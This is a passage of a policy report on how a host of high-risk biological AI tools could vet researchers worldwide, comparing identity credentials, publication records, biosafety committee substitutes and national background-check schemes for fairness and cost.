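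The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), which sets standards for sharing genetic and health data, designed a digital passport that builds on these logins. The passport holds a set of visas, each of which is a signed statement about the researcher from an organisation.

The researcher logs in through their home institution, and the system links their other accounts. Organisations that know the researcher then issue visas. *Implementation of the GA4GH researcher ID specifications in the ELIXIR AAI*, from CINECA, a project to connect health studies in Europe, Canada and Africa, describes the five types of visa in the first version of the standard. They cover a person's affiliation and role, the terms they have accepted, their status as a researcher, the datasets they have permission to use, and their linked accounts. When the researcher asks for data, the data provider's software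 reads the visas, checks who signed them and whether they have expired, and grants or refuses access.

GA4GH's *Researcher Identities* describes two kinds of access that the passport can serve. Registered access is open to anyone with recognised researcher status, while controlled access needs a decision about a particular dataset. An organisation that hosts biological AI tools could use registered access for its less hazardous tools and controlled access for the most dangerous.

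The system can also detect when someone changes jobs. CINECA's *Passport is the glue between the researcher, data and computing* recommends rechecking the researcher's affiliation at every login, so that access ends promptly when the job ends. A letter from a laboratory director won't show that the researcher has since left, so a host that accepts one should give the approval an end date and ask the director again before renewing it.

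ELIXIR, a European network for life-science data, describes a second route to the passport. According to its *Bona fide researcher service*, a researcher can gain recognised status if their home organisation confirms it, or if someone whose own organisation has confirmed them vouches for the applicant. ELIXIR listed the form for the second route as "coming soon", so this route may not have been in use. The idea would still suit B, because a foreign scientist who had worked with B could confirm that B is a researcher. Unlike the sponsors that Feldman and colleagues propose, this scientist would not necessarily have to supervise B or answer for B's conduct.

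A GA4GH Passport doesn't make the claims it carries more reliable. The host still has to decide which issuers to trust, and if it trusts only European and American ones, the system will have the same gaps as eduGAIN. GA4GH also designed the passport for patient data, where the main worry is privacy. Recognised researcher status might be enough for access to a database of genetic variants, but access to the most hazardous AI tools would also require a check of the project and a search for reasons to refuse the person.

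### ORCID records and publications

Researchers can create an ORCID record for free in minutes. ORCID doesn't check identity documents, and researchers can fill in much of the record themselves. Entries added by a university, publisher or funder are stronger evidence, because the record shows where they came from. Organisations generally have to become members to add such entries, so a researcher at a poor institution may have only self-reported ones. The host can therefore infer almost nothing from an empty record. A full record mainly saves staff time, because they can follow its links to papers and past employers.

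Publications help show that an applicant has done scientific work. A paper links a name to a subject, an institution and co-authors whom the host can contact. A series of papers on related questions also helps the host judge whether the proposed project is a natural next step. But a paper doesn't show whether the applicant still works at the institution it lists, and if the applicant has a common name, it may be unclear whether they wrote it.

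Many honest scientists have few papers or none. A company may keep its results confidential, and a recent graduate has not had time to publish. Staff at a public health laboratory may spend an outbreak writing reports for the ministry instead of papers. Some journals charge authors fees that a small laboratory can't pay, and some researchers publish in languages that the host's staff don't read. Any rule requiring recent work also counts against people who are returning from parental leave or illness, or whose laboratory closed in a war.

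Other work can show the same thing. B could point to surveillance reports or virus genomes that the laboratory has deposited in a public database. C could share analysis code, or ask the university that awarded C's doctorate to confirm the degree and send the thesis. This evidence takes longer to review than a list of papers, and the host would need a reviewer who knows the field.

### OpenAI's free programme for academics

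OpenAI's free chatbot programme for academics is one of the largest recent attempts to confirm academic status in many countries at once, and it uses several of the checks above. When the programme launched in July 2026, OpenAI limited it to recognised universities that award degrees and do a lot of research, according to *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. Applicants had to verify their affiliation and describe their current research and planned use of the chatbot.

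By 10 August, OpenAI had more than 13,000 applications, representing up to 65,000 users, for an initial 10,000 places. It put new applicants on a waiting list and planned to choose among the eligible ones by lottery. A lottery is a reasonable way to share out free accounts, but it would be a poor way to decide who may study a dangerous virus during an outbreak. A secure environment would therefore need enough staff to judge urgent cases quickly.

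About 20,000 researchers from 33 countries had joined by November, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Offers Free ChatGPT Plus To Indian Researchers For 1 Year* (2026). NDTV also reports that each applicant needs a recent paper on a site such as arXiv, bioRxiv or ChemRxiv. These sites host preprints, papers that researchers post before or without formal journal review. A preprint is weaker evidence of quality than a journal article, but posting one is usually free, which helps researchers who can't pay journal fees.

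According to its *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, OpenAI now plans to reach 200,000 researchers. It is awarding the next 50,000 grants first come, first served. Each approved researcher can bring in two collaborators, who may work at another university, and OpenAI asks the researcher to invite them at their academic email addresses. The collaborators don't each file a research record, so OpenAI relies on the approved researcher for part of the vetting.

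The programme shows that a company can confirm academic status in dozens of countries with an institutional email, a publication and a list of eligible institutions. The participation figures count only people who got in, so they don't measure false refusals. The launch conditions would also exclude applicants B and C, whatever they had published, because eligible institutions had to award degrees and B's laboratory and C's company don't. That limit is fair for OpenAI's purpose of supporting university research, but a host that used the same test for a pathogen tool would exclude many of the people who respond to outbreaks.

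### References and interviews

A reference can show things that documents can't, such as whether the applicant handles sensitive material responsibly. It is most useful when the host chooses the referee. The host might contact a co-author, a funder or the organiser of a regional laboratory network, and ask how they know the applicant, when they last worked together and whether the proposed project sounds like the applicant's work. References favour people with international contacts. A referee may also not want to criticise a colleague in writing, so a short telephone call often gets franker answers.

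An interview comes last because it takes the most staff time. A scientist from the host spends half an hour asking the applicant to explain the project, why it needs this tool and what they will do with the results. The interview shows whether the applicant understands the work, but it is poor evidence of honesty, because a competent person with bad intentions would understand it too. An interviewer may also mistake weak English, nerves or a bad connection for evasiveness. Asking everyone the same core questions, sending them in advance and offering an interpreter would help. Applicants with poor internet could answer by telephone.

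### How DNA synthesis companies check customers

Companies that make DNA to order have dealt with unfamiliar customers for much longer than AI developers have. They check each customer's name, organisation and delivery address against sanctions lists, and software compares the ordered sequence with known pathogens and toxins. If nothing matches, the company usually needs to confirm only that the customer belongs to a real organisation. If something does match, staff ask what the DNA is for. According to Carter and Butchello, they often want documents showing that the institution is legitimate, as well as the biosafety officer's signature. Staff then send the order, ask for more information or refuse.

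ISO 20688-2, an international standard published in 2024, includes requirements for screening orders and customers. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which worked with Microsoft on tiered access to sensitive data, offers free screening software and helps companies put customer checks into practice.

A 2024 US federal framework required researchers with government funding, as a condition of their grants, to buy only from suppliers that screen their orders. It placed no direct duty on companies selling to private or foreign customers. In May 2025 an executive order directed officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline.

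A small company usually needs little more than a website and a plausible address to order harmless DNA. Ordering DNA that resembles a pathogen's is harder. A large university has an office that can sign the form the same week, but a start-up, or a laboratory in a country that doesn't require a biosafety officer, may not have one. The DNA supplier's staff can check business registrations, grants or publications instead, but that takes time, and the supplier may decide that a small order isn't worth the trouble.

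An AI host could copy the timing of these checks. Companies ask the difficult questions only when an order calls for them, so most customers never face them. A host that can see what users ask could give B or C ordinary functions after a basic check, and ask about the project only when one of them requested something sensitive. However, companies also send parcels to a physical address, and a laboratory that receives parcels is probably real. An AI host would need another way to establish that.

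### Substitutes and their cost

Published timings for these checks are scarce, so the times in this table are rough estimates. They cover staff time for one applicant and leave out days spent waiting for replies.

| Check | Who may lack it | Substitute | Extra staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government ID that software can read | Refugees, holders of older paper cards | Video call with another official document, plus the employer's confirmation | 30–45 minutes |
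| Institutional email | Staff of laboratories without a reliable mail system | Call to the employer on an independently published number | 20–30 minutes |
| University login | Staff of companies, ministries and universities outside eduGAIN | Signed confirmation from the employer, with an end date | 30 minutes, then 10 at each renewal |
| ORCID entries from an employer or publisher | Staff of institutions that are not ORCID members | Direct check of the degree or job | 15–30 minutes |
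| Publications | Recent graduates, company and public health staff | Official reports, deposited data, code or a thesis | 30–60 minutes |
| References | People with few contacts abroad | Referee whom the host finds through a funder or regional network | 30–45 minutes |
| Video interview | People with poor connections or little English | Telephone interview with an interpreter, with questions sent in advance | 60 minutes or more |

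Few applicants would need every substitute. If 500 a year each needed two hours of extra work, that would come to 1,000 hours, or somewhat more than half of a full-time post. An international facility could afford that more easily than a university laboratory that had released a single model.

Some of this work has to be done only once for each institution. After the host has found B's laboratory, spoken to its director and recorded a reliable contact, checking the next applicant from there might take 20 minutes.

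An employer's letter, a call to the employer and a reference from the applicant's manager add little to one another, so a host would do better to replace one of them with a call to a funder or a former university.

### Applicants B and C

B probably has a passport or national identity card, so checking identity should be straightforward. A telephone call to the laboratory can replace the institutional email, and a signed confirmation with an end date can replace the university login. An ORCID record would add little, but B's surveillance reports and deposited genomes would show years of relevant work. The host could find a referee through a regional laboratory network without relying on B's contacts. After perhaps two hours of staff time, the host could be about as sure of B's identity, job and scientific background as it is of A's. It would still not know who reviews the safety of the work,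 because B's laboratory has no biosafety committee.

C's results would look better at first, with a valid ID and a working company email, but the host would learn little about the company from either. C has no university login, and an old account at the university where C studied would not be evidence of C's present job. The university can confirm C's doctorate, though, and a former supervisor can describe C's research. An interview is especially worthwhile here, because an interviewer who knows the field could ask C to talk through a past analysis and would soon see whether C understood it.

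The host could be confident that C is a trained bioinformatician with a sensible project and still know little about C's company, because C's degree and former supervisor date from before C's current job. To assess the company, the host would need evidence from outside it, such as a customer's account of its work or proof of independent funding.

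## Judging an institution that has no biosafety committee

Some vetting schemes count a biosafety committee in an institution's favour, which disadvantages applicant B regardless of B's conduct. Whether that is fair depends on what a committee would tell the host and whether the host could learn the same thing from someone else.

### What a committee does and where the idea came from

In 1975, biologists met at Asilomar in California to discuss the dangers of joining DNA from different organisms, which they had recently learned to do. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued safety guidelines the following year. Under the current version, an institution that takes NIH money for work with recombinant or synthetic DNA needs a biosafety committee of at least five people, two of whom must have no other connection with the institution.

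A scientist who wants to put a gene from a dangerous virus into a harmless one describes the genes, the organisms and her precautions on a form. The biosafety committee decides how strict the containment must be, checks that the laboratory and its staff can meet that standard, and can ask for changes or refuse. Riskier experiments cannot begin until it approves them. Since June 2025, NIH has required institutions to publish the minutes of committee meetings, so a host can check whether an American committee meets.

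Other countries give more of this work to the state. Canada licenses and inspects laboratories that handle human pathogens, and requires each licence holder to name a biological safety officer. Britain requires a safety committee for genetic modification, but the employer must also notify the Health and Safety Executive, a government regulator that can inspect the work and stop it. Brazil has a national commission of 27 members who serve two-year terms (Fernández Ríos, Rubinstein and Vicién, 2018, *Capacities for the Risk Assessment of GMOs*). Kenya, Ghana and Nigeria have national biosafety authorities, and in 2019 Nigeria extended its authority's powers to gene editing and synthetic biology (Masisi, Amougou and colleagues, 2026, *Governing synthetic biology and artificial intelligence (AI) convergence*). In other countries, a ministry may review a laboratory directly, or there may be no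 outside review.

A government inspector can judge a project more strictly than a committee can, because most committee members work for the same employer as the scientist. But the inspector may have no authority over the laboratory. Many of the African laws that Masisi and colleagues describe cover genetically modified organisms, so a laboratory that studies only natural viruses may fall outside them.

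### What country scores can tell a host

A host that knows nothing about a laboratory may judge it by its country instead. The World Health Organization (WHO) runs Joint External Evaluations, which are voluntary reviews of how well a country can prevent, detect and respond to health threats. The third edition, from 2022, has 56 indicators in 19 areas, one of which is biosafety and biosecurity, according to *Leveraging International Health Regulations (2005) to enhance health security*. Each indicator gets a score from 1 (no capacity) to 5 (sustainable capacity).

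The country scores itself first, and outside experts then review the evidence with it. South Sudan, for example, spent five days on its self-assessment in October 2017 with a team of 25 people from several ministries, according to *Joint external evaluation of the international health regulations (2005) capacity*. The two biosafety indicators score the national system and the country's training and practices, not individual laboratories.

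The outside experts matter because governments tend to rate themselves generously. In reports to WHO for 2016, 127 countries gave their own laboratory systems an average of 83 out of 100. External evaluators gave 74 countries an average of 2.8 out of 5 for laboratories, according to *Is countries' transparency associated with gaps between countries' self and external evaluations*. The groups of countries and the scales differ, so the size of the gap is uncertain, and the figures cover laboratory capacity in general. Still, 2.8 is just below the score for "developed capacity", which is hard to reconcile with an average of 83 out of 100. A host should expect some similar optimism when a laboratory describes its own safety.

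The Global Health Security (GHS) Index rates countries using public documents instead of visits. In its latest worldwide edition, from 2021, 94% of the 195 countries covered had no national oversight of dual-use research, meaning research whose results could also help someone cause harm. The GHS Index's *Tracking Progress and Building Resilience* (2026) gives newer figures for 54 African countries. Their average scores out of 100 were 18.2 for biosafety, 14.9 for biosecurity and just under 1.9 for dual-use research. Six of these countries had an agency responsible for overseeing dual-use research, and none had a law requiring that oversight.

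Researchers gathered the African data between June 2025 and January 2026, and universities in Tunisia and South Africa checked it, according to NTI's *Risky Business* (2026). Because the researchers relied on public documents, a ministry that supervises its laboratories well but publishes little would get a low score. Scores also depend heavily on definitions. The index counts 12 African countries with an agency responsible for biosafety law in 2026, but only one in 2021. Kenya, Ghana and Nigeria all had national biosafety authorities by 2021, so the index must have left out at least two of them, probably because those authorities were set up to regulate modified crops, not laboratories.

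Scores also go out of date. South Africa's biosecurity score rose from 6 to 54 in five years, so a host that relied on the 2021 figure would badly misjudge the country today. And a good score doesn't guarantee good conduct. The United States scored high in 2019, and Devex's *2021 GHS Index finds world dangerously unprepared for future pandemics* cites its poor response to COVID-19 as a reason to question the value of such assessments.

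The biggest problem with using a country's score is that laboratories in the same region differ so much. *A Tool for Assessment of Animal Health Laboratory Safety and Biosecurity* reports on a safety assessment that the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization tried out between 2015 and 2017 in 34 animal-health laboratories in 19 countries. In one region the laboratories scored between 3% and 74%. In the other, 17 laboratories from only four countries scored between 13% and 64%. The regional averages were 28% and 41%, a much smaller gap than the range within either region. The laboratories were not a random sample, but a host that judged them by region would have misjudged many of them.

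### Laws that exist only on paper

Looking for a biosafety law instead of a score is easy for a host but often misleading. By 2015, more than 43 African countries had ratified the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on genetically modified organisms that cross borders, but only 12 had a workable system for regulating them, according to Akinbo, Hancock and Makinde (2015), in *Relevance of Crop Biology for Environmental Risk Assessment of Genetically Modified Crops*. These figures are old and concern crops, so they don't show how many countries supervise virology laboratories now.

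Even a functioning national body can be short of time and expertise. Paraguay set up a biosafety commission for modified crops in 2012, and a three-year training programme helped it write better guidelines. Fernández Ríos and colleagues report that its members still fit the reviews around their other jobs, that they change fairly often, and that few of them are experts in assessing risk. They estimate that training a risk assessor takes three to five years of practice. One co-author worked for Monsanto Argentina, which had an interest in faster approval of modified crops, but the paper's account of part-time reviewers is plausible and would apply to many university committees too.

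People who work under these rules also doubt that others follow them. *Reasons for and barriers to biosafety and biosecurity training in health-related organizations* (Rutebemberwa, Aku and colleagues, 2020) reports a 2019 survey of 191 health workers and students at training workshops in Africa, the Middle East and Central Asia. Half agreed that failure to follow the law was a barrier to training, and 120 agreed that guidelines were poorly distributed. *Biosafety Initiatives in BMENA Region* (Khan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2016) reports an earlier survey of scientists in 11 countries, mostly in the Middle East and North Africa. In that survey, 47.5% rated national or institutional oversight, including committees, as poor, and 25% rated it good or excellent. But only about 11% of those invited took part, and people in six countries asked to see the questions on paper first to judge whether it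 was dangerous to answer. Neither survey shows how often a committee meets or what it decides.

Laboratories can improve quickly with help. US and African health agencies assessed ten public laboratories in Burkina Faso that handled dangerous pathogens. The laboratories scored 33% for biosafety and biosecurity and 5% for risk management. A year later, after training and other support, their average score across all areas had risen from 25% to 45%, according to *Strengthening Biorisk Management Capacities in Burkina Faso*. An old assessment of a laboratory can therefore mislead as much as an old score for its country.

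### Whether a committee is good evidence

A working committee shows that an institution spends time and money on oversight, gives the organization hosting an AI tool someone to contact, and leaves records. But the host mainly wants to know whether someone has thought about how a computing project could cause harm, and most committees were not set up to ask that.

Masisi and colleagues, most of whom work at African institutions, examined the laws, policies and biosafety bodies of selected African countries. The biosafety bodies assess containment, worker safety, food safety and the release of modified organisms into the environment. None explicitly requires an assessment of the AI models that researchers use, algorithm-optimised sequences or digital biological data. Review forms tend to cover the organism, the staff's qualifications and the safety procedures. A project could therefore pass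 review without anyone learning that an AI system had designed the sequence.

National AI policies don't fill the gap either. Nigeria's 2024 strategy and Kenya's 2025–2030 strategy cover topics such as economic growth and software but contain nothing specific about AI-assisted pathogen design, so a letter from a digital ministry would be no better than one from a biosafety authority.

The review is limited because Masisi and colleagues chose documents for their relevance instead of sampling them, and concentrated on countries that already had policies. They read rules but did not observe committees, so some committees may ask about AI without any rule requiring it. They also say the gap reflects the age of the systems and does not mean the institutions are deficient.

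The same gap exists in the United States, where biosafety committees originated. The NIH guidelines apply to work with physical molecules, so an American committee has no reason to review a project that stays on a computer. The guidelines also don't focus on deliberate misuse. From 2015, US policy assigned misuse review to a separate body at institutions that did certain kinds of dual-use research, though an institution could use its biosafety committee for both roles. If applicant A wants to run a prediction tool and make nothing in the laboratory, A's committee may never see the project. Confirmation that the committee exists would therefore give the host almost no information about A's plans.

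A host can learn more by asking who does the work of a biosafety committee than by asking whether the institution has one. Someone responsible at the institution should know about the project, and someone outside the research team should have considered how it could go wrong, including through misuse. If the team will make or handle anything dangerous, the laboratory should also be able to do so safely. This last requirement doesn't apply to purely computational projects.

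### How the WHO BioHub checks a laboratory

WHO already judges whether laboratories in very different countries can be trusted with dangerous material. Its BioHub, announced in 2021, stores virus samples at a laboratory in Spiez, Switzerland, and sends them to qualifying laboratories that request them. A laboratory does not need a biosafety committee to qualify.

Under the 15 criteria in WHO (2022), a laboratory needs a risk assessment for the planned work, a biosafety manual, and a biosecurity plan that covers staff reliability and control of sensitive information. It must also keep records of training, incidents, stocks and audits. Other criteria concern containment, staff health, maintenance and transport permits. WHO mentions a committee only in a diagram of how an institution might organise its safety work, so B's laboratory could qualify without one.

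The laboratory signs a transfer agreement, and WHO treats the signature as confirmation that the laboratory meets the criteria. The laboratory also fills in a checklist with each request and should be able to give a short outline of the study. WHO can ask for more details and review how the laboratory is doing. If the planned research could be misused, the laboratory must tell WHO before starting it, and an advisory group considers whether the research is acceptable.

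By May 2023, the BioHub had made 20 shipments to 14 recipients, including laboratories in Ghana, Brazil, India, South Africa, Germany and the United States. Deliveries took an average of 35 days from when the country first expressed interest (WHO, 2024). This shows that an international body can use one set of criteria for laboratories in rich and poor countries without taking months over each.

The WHO pilot is weaker evidence that the criteria keep out bad laboratories. The check relies heavily on what laboratories say about themselves, and WHO says only that it may explore formal accreditation. The pilot also covered only SARS-CoV-2, which was already spreading around the world, so a leak would have done less damage than a leak of a rare pathogen. WHO did not use the pilot to share mpox virus, despite requests.

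An AI host could borrow about six of the 15 criteria: the risk assessment, the biosecurity plan, the process for handling dual-use research, the training records, the incident reports and the audits. Most of the others concern freezers, air flow and transport, which matter only if the project leads to laboratory work. The host could also ask to see the documents, since inventing five years of incident reports is much harder than ticking a box.

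### What could stand in for a committee

A letter from the national authority is an obvious substitute, particularly where the authority inspects laboratories itself. The host first has to find the right authority. Masisi and colleagues point out that biosafety may fall under the environment ministry, biosecurity under the defence ministry and AI policy under a third. An authority that regulates modified crops may know nothing about a virology laboratory. If the health ministry owns the laboratory, its letter comes from the researcher's employer. Officials may also be reluctant to endorse a foreign computing project they have no power over. They might more readily answer factual questions, such as whether the laboratory has a licence and when an inspector last visited.

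If the applicant works with a foreign university that has a biosafety committee, that committee could review the project. The NIH guidelines already require something similar when NIH pays for work in a country that has no rules of its own. A committee that NIH accepts, or an equivalent body, must approve the project, and the country's government must accept it in writing. The project then has an experienced reviewer and a local authority that knows about the work. But a committee may refuse to review work its own university isn't involved in, and a laboratory without foreign partners has no such committee to ask.

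The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC) has two kinds of certification that a host could easily confuse. One is for institutions that handle high-risk pathogens. Africa CDC's *The regulatory and certification framework for institutions handling high risk pathogens* covers the design and safe running of containment laboratories. The African Society for Laboratory Medicine welcomes it as the continent's first shared standard for such laboratories, but adds that most African Union countries still lack comprehensive laws on biosafety, biosecurity and dual-use research (*Building a safer Africa starts with biosafety and biosecurity*).

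The other kind is for individual professionals, in subjects such as managing biological risk or maintaining safety cabinets. In February 2026, people from 15 West African countries took a five-day course in Dakar, and those who met the requirements sat the first-level examination, according to Institut Pasteur de Dakar's *Strengthening biosafety capacity* (2026). For the more demanding second level, candidates carry out improvement projects in their own countries, pass practical assessments and submit a portfolio to an examination committee, according to ASLM. By July 2025, candidates had taken more than 435 examinations, over 60% of them in Southern Africa (Masuku, 2025).

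A second-level certificate shows that someone at the laboratory understands biological risk and has improved safety somewhere, so that person would be a good contact for the host. But it doesn't show that the laboratory's managers listen to them. Masisi and colleagues also note that Africa CDC's certification covers physical containment and laboratory safety, with no level for AI design tools. Requiring the certificate would also be unfair, since the people most likely to have one live where the training has been running longest.

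ISO 35001, published in 2019, is an international standard for managing biological risk in laboratories. An independent auditor can check a laboratory against it in any country, which makes it the closest thing to a single global document. iTeh Standards' *Implementation guidance for biorisk management for laboratories and other related organizations* describes newer guidance that explains the harder requirements with examples, which should help laboratories without specialist staff. However, the laboratory has to prepare and pay for the audit, and public figures on how many laboratories hold a certificate are hard to find. The auditor examines how the laboratory manages risk in general and doesn't approve particular projects. A host could reasonably accept the certificate as good evidence of safe practice, but requiring it would mostly exclude poorer laboratories.

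A shared committee would review projects from many institutions by video call. Companies in the United States already run biosafety committees for hospitals that take part in gene therapy trials, so an institution doesn't need to staff a committee itself to get a proper review. An international host could recruit a virologist, a biosafety specialist, someone who understands the AI tool and members from several regions. This would be the only substitute designed to review the risk of misuse of the tool itself. It would also help applicant C, whose company may have no laboratory and so no reason to set up a biosafety committee.

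The main objection is that a committee on another continent can't inspect a laboratory or order it to stop. That matters less here than it would for an experiment, because the host can see the work in the secure environment and can end access. Finding members may be a harder problem, since Masisi and colleagues say that few people can assess both advanced molecular biology and AI systems. A committee that the host pays may also feel pressure to approve applications quickly, so its members would need fixed terms and the freedom to say no.

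Finally, the applicant could find a sponsor. But a sponsor might agree to answer for someone without having checked their project or laboratory, so the host would have to ask what the sponsor had looked at.

Nobody appears to have tested these substitutes against one another, so the ratings below are judgements.

| Evidence | Someone responsible knows about the project | Someone outside the team has considered misuse | The laboratory works safely |
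|---|---|---|---|
| Own committee's letter | Yes, if the project reached the committee | Rarely | Partly |
| Director's signed account, with safety records | Yes | No | Partly, on the laboratory's own evidence |
| National authority's letter | Perhaps | Rarely | Yes, if it inspects the laboratory |
| Partner's committee | Yes | Sometimes | Only as far as the partner has seen |
| Africa CDC certificate for a staff member | No | No | Shows trained staff |
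| ISO 35001 certificate | No | No | Yes, for management at the time of the audit |
| Shared committee | Yes | Yes | Only from documents |
| Sponsor | Yes | Only if the sponsor checks | Only if the sponsor knows the laboratory |

The director's account and a shared committee's review give the host most of what it needs for a computing project, and a laboratory with little money and no foreign partners can get both. The national authority and the ISO certificate become important when the project includes dangerous laboratory work.

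### Applicant B's project

Suppose B wants to use a high-risk tool to predict which mutations in a local virus would make an existing vaccine less effective. B will compare the predictions with samples the laboratory already sequences and will not create any new virus.

The host has already confirmed B's job with the director. It now asks the director for the biosafety manual, the latest audit, the incident records, and a signed account of who supervises B, who decides which projects go ahead, and who would deal with a security problem. If B's country is in Africa, outsiders may well have examined the laboratory, because 76% of African countries have a national laboratory that undergoes external quality review. These reviews mostly concern whether test results are accurate, so the host should read the report before counting it as evidence of safety.

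Next, the host looks for a national authority. It might find one that deals only with modified crops and has never visited the laboratory. The host can record that and continue the review, because this project involves no new laboratory work.

The shared committee then reads a two-page description of the project and talks to B for half an hour. It asks which virus B will study, what results B needs to take out of the environment, and who will see them. It might approve the predictions on condition that B takes out only a ranked list of mutations already present in patients, and comes back to the committee before testing any other mutations in the laboratory.

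B's project would then have had a closer review than A's, if A's university committee had no reason to look at A's computing work. To be equally sure of both projects, the host would have to send A's to the shared committee too, even though A's university has its own. That adds some delay for A, but neither researcher is then treated differently for having or lacking a committee at home.

The case is harder if B wants to make the mutated viruses and test them. The host then needs to know whether the laboratory can contain them, which the committee can't tell from a video call. Suppose the records show good training but no written risk assessments, the weakest area in the Burkina Faso laboratories. The host could approve the predictions but, until the laboratory had fixed the problem, withhold any results B would need to build new variants. Alternatively, a partner laboratory with an inspected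 containment facility could do the experiments while B kept control of the analysis.

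## Background checks where national systems differ

Governments hold most of the criminal and security records that a background check would search, but they share few of them with each other and even fewer with a private or international host.

### The US Security Risk Assessment

Under the Federal Select Agent Program, anyone who will have access to select agents, the pathogens and toxins the program covers, must first pass a Security Risk Assessment. A registered laboratory submits the person's name, and the person sends a form and fingerprints to the FBI. FBI analysts search the bureau's own records and those of other agencies. Officials at the health or agriculture department then grant or refuse access.

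The FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024) lists the records that analysts check: criminal and court records, warrants, immigration files, the no-fly list, military data, veterans' mental health records and classified files on current investigations. The only foreign police records on the list are Canadian. Analysts would find very little about someone who had lived in Brazil until last month unless another government had already told the United States about that person.

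The analysts look for "restricted persons", whom the law bars from access. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*, these include people facing charges for, or convicted of, a crime that carries more than a year in prison, fugitives, users of illegal drugs, people in the United States unlawfully, members of terrorist groups, people committed to a mental institution by a court, and people dishonourably discharged from the armed forces. Citizens of countries that the State Department has designated as sponsors of terrorism are also restricted, unless they are permanent US residents. Officials may also refuse someone whom a federal agency reasonably suspects of terrorism or of working for a foreign power.

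Some of these grounds have little to do with biological weapons. Anyone who has used marijuana in the past year is restricted, even in states where it is legal. A fixed list makes decisions predictable, but officials cannot overlook an old or irrelevant offence.

By July 2024, the FBI had completed 88,536 assessments and found 500 people to be restricted, about one for every 177 assessments. It has not said how many of the 500 were dangerous, and some people who knew they would fail probably never applied. The number of assessments also seems to include renewals, since approval lasts no more than three years. Between assessments, the FBI gets an automatic notice if the police arrest an approved person. Anyone refused has 180 days to appeal, but remains restricted while the appeal is pending.

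An international host couldn't use this system. The applicant must be in the United States, so applicant B could not get an assessment from home. Applicant A is at an American university but probably doesn't have one either, because computing work involves no select agents. If A moved to the United States a year ago, an assessment would cover little of A's adult life.

### Canada's security clearance

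Canada judges each applicant case by case instead of applying a fixed list of disqualifications. Under the Government of Canada's *Human Pathogens and Toxins Regulations* (2015), officials must review criminal records, police files and intelligence, the applicant's credit history, and an assessment by the security service. The minister must then grant clearance unless the applicant poses an undue risk. Officials weigh a past conviction by how serious and how old it is, and consider whether someone could pressure the applicant into helping with a crime. Nationality isn't one of the listed factors.

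Canada also does more than the United States to check applicants' records abroad. According to the Government of Canada's *Biosecurity* page, foreign applicants must supply a police certificate from every country where they have lived in the past five years. Canadians also need certificates if they have spent more than 90 days abroad for private reasons in that time. Both rules apply only where the country issues such certificates, and the page doesn't cover how officials treat time spent in countries that don't.

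For other government posts, Canadian officials can make enquiries abroad and interview the applicant, according to the Government of Canada's *Personnel security screening processes*. In 2018 the department that runs security checks on government contractors said applicants had more flexibility in how they accounted for time abroad. So in some cases Canada has chosen to accept other evidence from people with gaps in their records, although it could refuse them.

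The regulations also require officials to consider whether another country has refused the applicant a clearance, and why. The reason matters because a government may refuse a scientist for spying or for belonging to an opposition party.

### Britain's clearance for foreign researchers

Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) covers foreign postgraduate students and researchers in subjects that could help someone develop weapons. A separate 2001 law lets the police ask laboratories who has access to listed pathogens. Of the three national schemes, ATAS is the closest to vetting for an AI tool because it controls access to knowledge rather than physical samples. But it applies only to people studying or working in Britain, so it wouldn't cover someone who logged in from abroad.

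The UK's Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office (FCDO) runs the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS). Applicants describe their studies, jobs, publications, funding and planned research, and name two referees, ideally people they have known for more than three years, one of them from their home country. Officials check all this against academic and official records. Under the FCDO's ATAS guidance, officials treat anything they can't confirm as false and refuse the application. This is hard on someone whose university has closed, has lost its records in a war or doesn't answer letters.

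Citizens of 38 countries don't need the certificate. Most of these countries are European, and none are African or Latin American. An American or Singaporean researcher therefore skips a check that a Kenyan or Brazilian doing identical work must pass, whatever is known about either of them. Researchers with a second passport from an exempt country also skip the check.

ATAS decisions take at least 30 working days and there is no fast track, which would be a serious problem for a host during an outbreak. US officials can speed up an assessment in a public health emergency. Outsiders can't easily tell how many honest people ATAS turns away. When a member of parliament asked how many Chinese applicants had succeeded or failed, the government declined on national security grounds to give figures for any country, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development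 Office*.

### Countries with no scheme

Many countries have no equivalent system. There is no good count of them, although low biosecurity scores in the GHS Index suggest that such countries are common in Africa. A laboratory there may check its own staff, and a ministry may vet everyone it hires, but neither check produces a clearance that a foreign host could ask to see.

| System | Who needs it | What officials check | What they are likely to miss | Effect of nationality |
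|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Security Risk Assessment | People with access to select agents | US criminal, court, immigration, military and intelligence records | Most records held abroad | Bars citizens of designated countries without permanent residence |
| Canadian clearance | People with access to the most sensitive pathogens | Police files, intelligence, credit history and foreign police certificates | Years spent in countries that issue no certificate | Foreigners supply extra documents |
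| British ATAS | Foreign students and researchers in sensitive subjects | Academic and official records, with referees | Problems among people from exempt countries | 38 nationalities exempt |
| No national scheme | Nobody | Whatever the employer chooses | Depends on the employer | Depends on the employer |

### Why a police certificate is not enough

An international host could ask applicants to bring their own records, such as a police certificate, which lists a person's convictions in one country or confirms that they have none. Some applicants may be unable to supply one, because the cost and danger of getting a certificate vary widely from country to country. Its reliability varies widely too.

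Some countries don't issue certificates to private individuals, and others may require the person to apply or give fingerprints within the country. Someone who has worked in three countries needs three certificates. The applicant may have to pay for each one, for a translation and perhaps for a journey to the capital. The host could refund these costs, but the applicant would still lose weeks waiting.

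A blank certificate may also be weak evidence that an applicant has no convictions. If local courts keep paper files and rarely send them to the national police, an official can truthfully report that the central register has no entry for someone who was convicted. Little has been published on how often this happens, so the host has no sound basis for trusting one country's certificates more than another's.

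The worst problem is that the state issuing a criminal record certificate may have its own interest in what it contains. A scientist who published outbreak figures against a government's wishes may have a conviction for spreading false information. Requesting a certificate can also reveal to the authorities where an exile now lives and what work they do. A government with a secret weapons programme could give its own agent a clean record.

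Sending the information elsewhere also has risks. Britain requires an ATAS certificate even from people applying for asylum, if their course or job falls within the scheme. The FCDO says in its privacy notice that it shares applicants' data with other bodies, including "foreign governments", to process applications, and that it keeps the data for 20 years. The notice doesn't name the governments, so an exile might reasonably decide not to apply.

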